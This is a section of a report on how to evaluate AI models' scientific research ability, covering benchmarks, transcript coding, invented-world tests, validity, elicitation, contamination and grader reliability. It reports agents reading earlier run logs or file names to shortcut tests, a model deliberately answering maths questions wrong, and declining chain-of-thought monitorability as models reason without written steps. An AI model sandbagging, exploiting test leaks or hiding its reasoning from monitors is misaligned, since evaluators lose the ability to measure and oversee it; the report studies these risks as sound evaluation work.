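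Turning a model into a research agent made its answers more persuasive but not much more accurate. For GPT-5.2, the persuasiveness score rose from 0.688 to at least 0.741 with each of three agent designs, while the score for agreement with later research rose from 0.619 to at most 0.648. One agent cited relevant evidence about testing robots and other AI systems with bodies, but ranked that topic last because the tools were immature. The reference answer ranked it first because the lack of good tests was the main thing holding the area back. When Tian and colleagues made agents check the step from evidence to decision, the agreement score rose by another 0.028.

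Agreement with later papers is an imperfect measure of research judgement, because researchers follow fashions. An agent that recommended an excellent direction that everyone else neglected would score badly.

### Choosing the next step in a research session

Developers can test a model's research judgement on their own staff's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one such test. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher took a step that led the session off course before it got back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's step was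 better.

The judge preferred suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

It would be easy to read this as saying that the model now has better judgement than the researchers. But the company chose moments at which the human had gone wrong, which raises the model's rate a great deal. Suppose the human and the model are equally good. Each picks a good next step 80% of the time, independently of the other, and the judge tosses a coin when both steps are good or both are bad. Over all moments, the model wins half of the comparisons. Now keep only the moments when the human picked a bad step. The model picks a good one 80% of the time and wins, and in the remaining 20% it wins the coin toss half of the time:

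$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90.$$

A model no better than the human now appears to win 90% of the time. At moments when the human picked a good step, the same model wins only $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ of the time.

Anthropic says that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison, and a footnote gives the other half of the picture. On 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one moment in five were a detour and the rest were like these, the model's overall rate would be about

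$$0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.20 \approx 0.29.$$

This figure is rough because the real share of detours isn't public and the 20% isn't broken down by model. The model also wasn't necessarily worse in the other 71% of cases, which include any cases where it suggested the same strong step as the researcher.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. It amounts to about 17 more wins out of 129. Still, nobody tested the models' suggestions, so the judge was comparing a step known to have gone badly with one whose outcome was unknown.

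### Ideas that succeed when someone carries them out

An untested idea can look better than it is. To measure this effect, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the results, and the team compared these scores with the ones the ideas had received before anyone carried them out.

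| Source of the idea | Overall score before | Overall score after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human experts | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model's ideas had the higher scores at first but the lower scores at the end. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the scores of the model's ideas clearly fell further. The model is more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do. It is still a good reason to distrust any test that rates ideas without carrying them out, including most of those above.

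The newest outcome-based test is much more favourable to AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is designed to test the choice of experiments separately from the ability to program them. The participant, either a model or a human, only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. The eight tasks are unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data, and each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics chip. At least two human experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting their experiments, and the best of their attempts set the standard.

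The measure compares how much computing time the model and the best expert on each task need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, so on average it chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts. The figure for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

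This is consistent with the poor judgement that Claude Opus 4.8 showed in its six-day projects. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, and Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem, gave a score after every submission, and chose tasks with quick feedback. The agents had no such score when they worked on the personality and hospital-alarm questions. A developer who says today that its best model lacks research taste would need to specify which part of research taste it lacks, because a model can now beat experts at choosing experiments when it has a score to improve.

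To show good judgement about what to study, the model would also have to choose the question, and somebody would have to carry out its choice alongside those of human researchers. Kanke proposes a small version of this, in which agents and researchers each get the same budget to divide among their own experiments and can change their plans after the first results. An agent that spent the money on its most obvious idea would have less left for a better one.

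## Testing how a model reasons

Endothelial cells line the blood vessels, and biologists can recognise them by the gene PECAM1. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted this gene from a dataset and asked an AI agent which gene identifies the dataset's endothelial cells. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left", and the benchmark gave the agent full marks.

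The agent's answer is correct, but the agent remembered it or ruled out the other options instead of deriving it from the data. Both methods work only when somebody has already found the answer. Open-ended research has no answer key, and even an unreliable method is sometimes right, so readers have to check how the agent reached a new result to judge whether to believe it.

The researcher from earlier, whose chatbot gives worse answers late in long conversations, should consider rival hypotheses, such as that users ask harder questions later on. She should look for evidence that could refute her favourite explanation, for instance by shuffling the order of the questions, and change her mind if the decline then disappears. If she has only twelve conversations, she should say that she can't tell yet. These habits make up a large part of what this report calls reasoning style.

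Testers assess a model's reasoning in three ways. They categorize each step in the transcript of a run, put the agent in an invented world whose rules only the testers know, or change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Agents that ignore their own results

For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Kevin Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains and coded transcripts on a large scale. In some tasks the agent follows a fairly well-known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. In others it has to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions are in a simulated solution, which it does by adding reagents, doing flame tests and watching for coloured solids. The hardest version of that task has 15 or more candidate ions,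 some of which react alike, and too little sample to try everything.

The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds. One scaffold, ReAct, makes the agent write down its reasoning between tool calls. The agents scored close to full marks on the easier procedures, but even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the hardest ion and molecule problems.

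To study the reasoning, the team analysed just over 600 ReAct transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or judgement, and linked related steps. Human experts mostly agreed with its labels. A hypothesis not linked to any test counts as an untested claim, and a result that informs no later step counts as ignored evidence.

| Share of transcripts in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | All |
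|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% | 68% |
| made an untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% | 53% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% | 71% |
| revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% | 26% |
| tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 13% | 2% | 6% | 7% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify a molecule from its spectrum. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum that this structure would produce. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, while the matching signal in the real data came from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

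### What the percentages count

Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of transcripts, which doesn't mean they ignored 68% of their evidence. Longer runs offer more chances to ignore a result. If an agent ignores each result with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, it will ignore at least one in about 40% of runs with 10 results and 79% of runs with 30.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks but also had the highest rate of ignored evidence, possibly because it tended to make more tool calls than the other models. The labelling rules also treat every tool output as evidence, so a routine message that the agent has no reason to mention again can apparently count as ignored. This would fit the finding that the rate was 82% in procedural tasks and 60% in tasks that require hypotheses. Never revising a hypothesis isn't necessarily a fault either, since the first one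 may have been right.

Krishnan told Science News, in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, that even with clear evidence against a line of investigation, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". His team's figures don't support so strong a statement, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of its transcripts and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. The agents' untested claims, and how rarely they tested one idea in several ways, support the criticism better. But the team gives no rates for human chemists on the same tasks, so it's hard to say how far below a good scientist these agents were.

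The models are also old, with GPT-4o released in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Apparently only GPT-OSS-120B produced separate reasoning text in these runs, so the rates may not hold for agents whose models reason at length before they act.

### Whether the model or the scaffold is to blame

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds can't fix these failures. They measured the language model's reasoning ability with separate questions. In their statistical model of success, this ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation, the choice of task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

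The last figure, 1.5%, depends on which scaffolds they compared. Both were simple loops that differ mainly in how the agent expresses its actions, and neither had a separate planner or a second agent to criticise the first. So the figure shows only that the choice between these two loops hardly matters. A more elaborate scaffold can matter a lot. For example, Anthropic's experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's kernel speed-up. The rates in the table come only from ReAct, so they don't compare scaffolds.

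A second experiment supports the conclusion better. The team gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run and had them continue from there. In tasks such as building a program to predict a material's properties, one or two of these steps were enough to raise the success rate. In the ion and molecule tasks, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, because they couldn't build on a good start.

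### Two experiments in an invented world

A transcript shows that an agent ran an experiment, but a reader may need to know the field well to tell whether the experiment was useful. If the evaluators invent the world the agent studies, they can calculate what each experiment could reveal.

Suppose stones grow in certain liquids in an invented world. An agent has seen a stone grow in warm blue liquid, and it considers two hypotheses equally likely: warmth makes stones grow, or blue liquid does. It can put the next stone in warm or cold blue liquid.

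Both hypotheses predict that the stone will grow in warm blue liquid. The agent could repeat this experiment fifty times, get the predicted result each time, and still know nothing about which hypothesis is right. In cold blue liquid, the stone should grow only if the colour matters. Say the instrument that measures growth gives the wrong reading one time in ten. If it reports growth, the probability that colour is the cause rises from 0.5 to

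$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

A tester can turn this into a score for each experiment, whatever its result, by working out how much uncertainty it should remove on average. Choosing between two equally likely hypotheses takes one bit of information. The warm blue liquid provides none and the cold blue liquid provides about half a bit:

$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53.$$

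But the score depends on which hypotheses are listed. A third hypothesis is that stones might need both warmth and blue liquid. If the stone doesn't grow in the cold, both this hypothesis and the first remain possible, so an agent that concludes "warmth" has stopped too early. It still needs to try warm, clear liquid.

### ARIA's hidden rules and fictitious instruments

ARIA, a British agency that funds research, built five worlds of this kind. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes them as simplified versions of chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause-and-effect problems, with laws that differ from Earth's. Each world has about five rules and three to six made-up instruments. The details are secret, to keep them out of future models' training data. The scaffold, Albert, runs for up to 24 hours and assigns separate agents to propose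 hypotheses, choose one to test and run the experiment.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, which had some rules that no model found. Scores had still risen a lot over the six months before the test came out in June 2026.

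GPT-5.5 can't have recalled the laws of a newly invented world, so it must have worked out the chemistry from its experiments. This is good evidence that newer models can follow data that conflict with what they learned in training. It is weaker evidence of how efficiently they do it, because ARIA scores the final theory, not the individual experiments.

The scoring is generous in other ways too. Each model gets three runs per world and only the best one counts, so a model that finds one, one and four rules scores four. There is no penalty for wrong rules, so a model could submit five true rules among fifteen false ones and get full marks. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a model avoids claiming rules it has too little evidence for. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and would like to penalise false claims in later versions.

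When some early agents could see the logs of previous runs, they also tried to read those instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another. Looking up earlier results is sensible for a researcher, but it invalidates a test of whether an agent can work out the rules itself.

ARIA also tested scaffolds on a separate task, finding a good recipe for a material with 40 adjustable ingredients. Letting the agents write their own analysis programs, or carry general lessons from one run to the next, brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. Some agents wrote programs so large that they ran out of time. These additions change the scaffold much more than a switch between two simple loops does, so the result is better evidence that a scaffold doesn't easily make up for the model's poor choices.

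### Changing the evidence under the agent

Zhang and Li edited real data to test whether an agent's conclusions depend on the evidence. For 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, they made versions of the data files in which the evidence was intact, missing or reversed. They reversed it, for example, by moving a gene's activity from one cell type to another. They checked each edit with a statistic chosen in advance and ran the same agent afresh on every version.

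A right answer counts as grounded in evidence only if the agent also changes or qualifies it when the evidence is missing, and switches to the other answer when the evidence is reversed. The Claude agents, which included the recent Opus 5.5, answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of their answers were both correct and grounded. When the evidence was reversed, the agents followed it in 61% of runs.

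The agents could read the data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The models' prior knowledge of the genes had apparently been overriding the evidence.

A good biologist might do the same, because a famous marker gene in the wrong kind of cell would most likely mean the file was mislabelled. But a biologist would mention the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the original answer did not. The missing-evidence versions are less fair to the agents, because the questions were multiple choice and had no "can't tell" option. When Zhang and Li added one, the credit for answers without evidence fell by more than half.

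*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) inserts some false results into an agent's investigation. The test turns 30 neuroscience papers into trees of inquiry steps. The agent gets a paper's topic, proposes a subtopic, designs a study and receives a result. It then decides whether to repeat the study, move to another subtopic or draw a conclusion. A program matches each proposal to the closest step in the tree, and gives hints if none is close enough. The false results sound plausible but contradict the paper, and an agent is counted as catching one if it immediately asks to repeat the study.

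When Cui showed models the fake results on their own and asked whether they were valid, many did about as well as guessing. During an investigation, models sometimes caught fewer than half of the fakes. Cui calls this "cognitive tunneling", in which the effort of keeping a long story coherent makes models less likely to doubt the results.

The comparison with guessing is misleading, though, because an agent that rarely asks for a repeat will catch few fakes even if it has good reasons whenever it does ask. According to Cui, agents repeated genuine studies far less often than fake ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Suppose an agent questions 30% of the fakes and 2% of the genuine results. It is clearly not guessing, but it catches fewer than half of the fakes because its threshold for doubting a result is too high.

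In InquiTree, no model explored more than about 35% of a tree's subtopics, and all but one did worse on papers published after their training data ended. This suggests that part of their apparent skill was memory, although 30 papers are too few to be sure. Each tree also contains only the route the human researchers took. When an agent proposes a different study, the program responds that the study isn't possible, even if it is an excellent idea. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

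### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Transcript coding assumes that a model writes down the reasoning it uses. Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares a reasoning model to a person whose fitness trainer asks for ten crunches over the phone. The person can make noises of effort and say they're done without doing any. Science News reports that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still get right answers.

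The text that a model writes before answering, called its chain of thought, may be a justification for an answer that the model has already reached internally. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found, in experiments on four models, that this text can mislead even when the model can't get the answer without writing it.

Models also depend less and less on written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models. It finds that many of the properties that let people follow what a model is doing are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, GPT-6 Astra wrote no working and still solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the limit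 for previously tested models was about six minutes.

Redwood Research's earlier *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a broader set of questions. It found that GPT-5.5, with no written steps, succeeded half of the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models could answer this way had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to answer without written steps improves as models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture. It will therefore probably keep growing as developers build better models, whether or not they aim for it.

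This can distort a transcript-based test in either direction. An agent might consider and reject a rival hypothesis without writing anything about it, and the coders would record an untested claim. Or it might write a careful paragraph about contrary evidence that had no influence on its answer, and they would record good practice. If a newer model seems to consider fewer hypotheses than an older one, it may be reasoning worse or just writing less.

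Even a complete and honest-looking transcript can't establish how a model reasons because, as Zhang and Li point out, two agents could produce exactly the same transcript on one dataset and respond differently if the data changed. AI judges that read the transcripts also did badly in practice. In nearly nine out of ten cases, judges given the original answer key preferred runs that ignored the reversed evidence to runs that followed it.

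Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes the chain of thought more informative about what the model goes on to do. Testers can also rely more on actions, because running an experiment leaves a record even if the model doesn't write down its reasoning. This is how testers could tell from the logs of the six-day projects that an agent never started over.

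### Whether human method is the right standard

The coding scheme of Ríos-García and colleagues rewards patterns such as conjecture followed by refutation, which they take from the philosopher Karl Popper. A critic could object that this standard suits reasoners who can keep only a few ideas in mind and run only a few experiments. An agent that can run ten thousand simulations might find the answer without stating a hypothesis. Human scientists also cling to favourite theories, and science has still made progress. The critic could also point to Claude's operator without invariant subspaces, which a proof checker could verify regardless of how Claude found it.

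Jablonka argues that people in science usually can't trust a result unless they trust the process behind it. The proof is an exception because Lean can verify it regardless of how it was produced. No such checker exists for a claim about why a drug fails in some patients, so readers have little basis for trusting the claim if the method is unfamiliar.

The critic is still right that a particular sequence of steps makes a poor standard, and Zhang and Li's measure doesn't need one. It tests only whether the answer changes when the evidence does, so the agent can use any method. An agent that gives the same answer whatever the data show didn't use the data to choose it, which is as bad for a machine as for a person. However, the measure is hard to extend to open-ended research, because the tester has to know what the altered data ought to show.

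## Checking that a test measures research ability

When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes, agents working without any data fell from 87% accuracy on those ten tasks to 27%, close to guessing, while the accuracy of agents that had the data barely changed. An agent given the real names could therefore have got most of the marks without using the data.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. Evaluators should check this first, because careful grading can't fix a test of the wrong ability. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes models that got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. Evaluators can easily check for this problem by running the test once with the evidence removed.

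### Whether the score predicts research

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes content validity from criterion validity. A test has content validity if it covers the whole ability rather than only the part that is easy to measure, and criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside measure, such as performance in real work.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or didn't define it at all, and slightly less than half gave no argument or evidence that they measured it. The review itself, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), reports that only about a third of the benchmarks included a human score for comparison. A benchmark's official answers can also be wrong. Zhang and Li found 22 questions in one biology benchmark that a simple statistic could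 settle, and in four of them the data didn't support the benchmark's answer.

An evaluator can check whether a test gives similar results to other tests of the same ability and different results from tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this method to 56 benchmarks and warns that few, if any, have been validated, so a new test may agree with an old one that is also bad. Disagreement between similar tests is easier to interpret. Models have produced contradictory results on CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench, two similar tests of replicating published work, so at least one of them probably measures something else.

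Comparing scores with research results is more informative. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, asked models 1,125 questions tied to 43 research situations. They then ran several models on eight projects. In each project, a model proposed a candidate, such as a molecule, received a computed result and tried to improve on it.

Scores on the questions only partly predicted success in the projects. Models that were good at predicting molecular properties also did well at improving organic molecules. But although GPT-5 scored 85% on questions about retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to its ingredients), no model beat traditional software at planning whole routes. The best model at that task was GPT-4o, an older model with no reasoning step. In another project, the models showed little knowledge of a class of metal compounds,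 yet three of them found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 suggestions.

Both exceptions make sense. If a model gets each step of a route right 85% of the time, it gets a whole five-step route right only $0.85^5 \approx 44\%$ of the time. Bad guesses matter less in a search for the best compound, because the model can discard them and keep the best one. But eight projects are too few to estimate the correlation well, and the models date from 2025. A program also scored every project, so even this comparison doesn't test whether a model can choose a question or decide what evidence would answer it.

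Newer models show a similar gap. The two that roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index performed very differently in Hong's test of real work. Hong and colleagues suggest three reasons why models do better on benchmarks than on real work. Test makers often choose tasks that separate new models from old ones instead of tasks that compare models with people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

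A test that ranks whole papers can still measure mainly one part of research. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) examines a tournament in which language models compare economics papers. A paper's rank correlated more strongly with how well the study was carried out (0.398) than with the quality of its idea (0.216). Winning such a tournament is therefore better evidence of competent data work than of a good research question.

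One remedy is to use several kinds of test. *EAIRA* (Cappello et al., 2025) describes how Argonne National Laboratory combines multiple-choice and open questions with two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers study a model in detail as it assists with research tasks in a controlled setting. In the other, they collect many scientists' ordinary exchanges with models.

Another remedy is to repair the tasks. In *AutoSciBench*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) have agents attempt a task, look for shortcuts in their logs and rewrite the task to remove them. Average accuracy on the resulting tasks was 22.4 percentage points lower than on human-made ones in computational biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science. But the system keeps revising a task until agents find it hard, and a task can be hard because of a trap that no scientist would meet. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show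 that the new tasks are closer to research.

### Whether the model had a fair chance

A valid test can still produce a misleadingly low score if the elicitation is poor. In an early pilot, Kirgis and colleagues found that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Codex, couldn't use the OpenClaw scaffold effectively. If they had published that run, readers might have mistaken a mismatch between model and software for a lack of research ability. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train small models, the testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

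Time limits cause a similar problem. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5 Pro the 86 questions that leading models did worst on, and it timed out on eight of them. Counting those eight as right instead of wrong would raise its score by about nine percentage points, a large difference on a set where the other models scored under 12%.

The effect of reasoning effort on scores varies widely. On one task, judging whether a molecule meets a common rule of thumb for drugs, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 65% to 100% with reasoning. When GPT-5 went from medium to high effort, its score rose from 53% to 60% in chemistry but fell from 70% to 69% in biology. The maximum setting isn't always best. Opus 4.8 often timed out at maximum effort in the pilots for the six-day projects, so the team used the next setting down.

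In *Scientist World* (2026), which gives agents many research environments built from papers, neither computing hours nor the number of steps explained more than 2% of the variation in scores. Extra budget could still help, because agents may work longest on the problems they find hardest, which would hide any benefit.

A short calculation shows how much the set-up matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do a task. In a poor set-up, a model that can do it still fails 40% of the time, while a model that can't always fails. After one failed run, the probability that the model can do the task is

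$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29.$$

If the set-up is good enough that a capable model fails only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model is capable to about 0.05. The same failure is much stronger evidence of inability when the evaluator has put effort into elicitation.

The evaluator should therefore try more than one scaffold, including the developer's own, and report how the score changes with budget and effort. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Someone should also read the failed runs for crashes, time-outs and limits set too low, like the token budget that GPT-6 Astra mistook for a finding. Two-thirds of Kirgis and colleagues' forecasters said the scaffold might explain a failure, which is why the rerun in Codex mattered.

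### Whether the model could have seen the answer

Contamination is the presence of a test's answers in training data or on pages the model can reach. It can make remembering a result look like discovering it. Ahmed and colleagues ran a test similar to a shadow evaluation in the natural sciences, but according to Kirgis and colleagues, the test used studies that were already published, so an agent that reached the right conclusion may have read it.

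To test a model on answers it hasn't already seen, evaluators usually use unpublished questions, material newer than the model's training data, or private data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends judging AI scientists by what they discover from now on, and points to CASP, a long-running test of protein-structure prediction. CASP's organisers compare predictions with structures that laboratories have not yet released, so nobody can look them up.

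A late publication date alone is weaker protection, because an agent with web access can find a paper published after its training ended, and a finding may circulate in talks and drafts before publication. The InquiTree results suggest that later dates still help.

Questions based on unpublished papers also become less useful as tests once the papers are public. The Personas paper is now public, so a newer model with full web access could find the answer there. Comparing that model fairly with Opus 4.8 on the same question would require restricting the newer model's web access, which changes the test. Kirgis and colleagues can instead recruit researchers with new unpublished papers, but the new questions may be easier or harder.

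Private data can reveal an answer through details that the evaluator overlooked. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, an agent read an old file name inside a compressed file and discovered that they had swapped some data. Zhang and Li then ran every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such traces. They also audited 2,944 runs for attempts to reach anything outside the permitted workspace or find the benchmark's answers, and found none.

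### How far the graders agree

When people or models grade research, a second grader should independently mark at least part of the same work. Suppose two graders read 100 transcripts and record whether the agent ignored evidence. Both say yes 40 times and both say no 30 times. They disagree on the other 30, each saying yes to 15. Their 70% agreement overstates how reliable the grading is, because they would agree about half the time by chance.

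Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder says yes 55 times and no 45 times. If they gave those answers at random, they would agree at a rate of

$$p_e = 0.55 \times 0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.45 = 0.505,$$

so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.39.$$

The coders' agreement was only about 39% of the way from chance to perfect, so a percentage based on their labels could change a lot with a different coder.

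Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the behaviour is rare. If two coders each find five cases of cheating in 100 transcripts but have no cases in common, they agree on 90% of the transcripts, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The usual remedy for a low kappa is to clarify the rules with examples, have the coders label fresh transcripts and report the new figure. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right, because they can make the same mistakes.

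### AI graders and AI-written proposals

Researchers at Kavli IPMU, a physics institute at the University of Tokyo, may have found a shared mistake of this kind. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues started with eight projects that experts had thought up without AI. For each project, a human researcher wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers and two newer AI models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

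| Reviewers | Average for human-written plans | Average for AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

All the reviewers gave the human plans nearly the same average score, but they disagreed about the AI plans, which both AI reviewers rated almost a point higher. The gap was largest for clarity and structure and smallest for whether the methods suited the goal. Both AI reviewers gave ChatGPT's plans the highest scores, so neither favoured its own company's model. They seem to have rated the AI plans higher because of a writing style that models share.

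Both AI reviewers also correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote each plan, so removing the names hadn't blinded their reviews. Asking a model to score the plans before guessing who wrote them didn't remove the gap.

Calling this a bias assumes that the human scores are closer to the truth, and nobody carried out the plans to check. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and all four helped write the study. They preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, so their preferences varied a lot between projects even though the average scores were equal. Still, an evaluator who replaced the human reviewers with these models would have concluded that the AI plans were clearly better, while the human panel saw no difference overall.

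AI graders can be too harsh as well as too generous, so subtracting a point from every AI-written plan's score wouldn't be a safe correction. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), another comparison of AI and human reviewers of research proposals, a Claude Sonnet model scored proposals 0.83 points too low on average. One AI judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the human panel's, compared with 0.58 for individual human reviewers. An AI grader can rank proposals poorly even when its average score is about right.

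AI reviewers were also too generous in the six-day projects, where the agents' own reviewer mostly gave "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. Since both final papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

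An evaluator can test an AI grader by giving it a mix of good human papers and papers with known errors, then checking whether it tells them apart. The grader's instructions also affect its judgments. Zhang and Li's AI judges usually preferred runs that ignored reversed evidence, but when told to grade whether the answer followed from the data, they preferred the better run more than 70% of the time.

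### How much two rejections can show

Suppose experts reject all of an agent's $n$ papers. If each paper independently has a probability $p$ of acceptance, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If every paper is rejected, the upper bound on the agent's acceptance rate is about 78% for two papers, 18% for 15, and under 10% for 30. Two rejections alone therefore can't rule out that the agent's papers would usually be accepted. At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, as ICLR's main conference did in 2025, two typical human papers would both be rejected about 46% of the time.

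But the formula treats a paper that narrowly misses the bar the same as one that fails badly. The reviews and logs for the two papers from the six-day projects also showed how badly the papers failed and why. This is much stronger evidence of a serious problem than two rejections alone, though it doesn't show how often the problem would occur on other questions.

The formula also requires independent papers from the range of questions the evaluator cares about. Kirgis and colleagues made five runs, including the pilots and the rerun, but all used the same two questions. Treating the runs as five independent papers would lower the bound to 45% without justification. *Into the Unknown* has a similar limitation, because all its agents worked on the same 15 problems.

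Adding questions usually helps more than repeating the same one. *Scientist World* uses many environments partly because luck affects research, and a sound plan can fail on one problem and succeed on another. An evaluator with money for 30 runs could run 15 questions twice each, which would show how much results vary between runs as well as between questions. The calculation works only if the evaluator publishes every attempt.

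### Whether the model behaves differently in a test

A model may recognise a test and act differently than in ordinary use. It may follow rules more carefully or do worse than it could. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that reviewers would grade them by the NeurIPS criteria. They argue that tests are increasingly hard to hide from capable models, and that vague instructions might have led the agents to aim for the wrong thing.

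Telling agents about reviewers makes sense for measuring ability, but it weakens the evidence about honesty. The agents reported negative results and corrected their subagents' errors, but they might be less careful when nobody has mentioned a review. To check, an evaluator can run similar tasks with and without signs of a test and compare both with records of ordinary work.

If a model solves a problem without cheating, it can solve that problem, but a failure shows a lack of ability only if the model tried, which the evaluator has to assume. One warning sign of deliberate underperformance is that a model fails easy tasks while solving harder ones that need the same skill. Another is that its score drops when the instructions attach a consequence to doing well, as in the experiment where a model deliberately got mathematics questions wrong.

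### The evaluators' own expectations

An evaluator who expects a model to fail can choose harder questions, stop improving the scaffold too soon or notice only the log entries that fit that expectation. One who expects success can choose easy questions and grade generously. Fixing decisions in advance prevents some of this. Zhang and Li, for example, registered the statistic for verifying each edit to the data before they used it, so they couldn't choose a more convenient one later.

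Recording forecasts beforehand makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious. Half of the collaborators who made forecasts for Kirgis and colleagues expected the agent to review its own work productively. The reviews found real problems that the agents failed to fix, so it's unclear whether those forecasters were right. A better question would have been whether the agent would change its main experiment after a bad review, because anyone can check that in the log.

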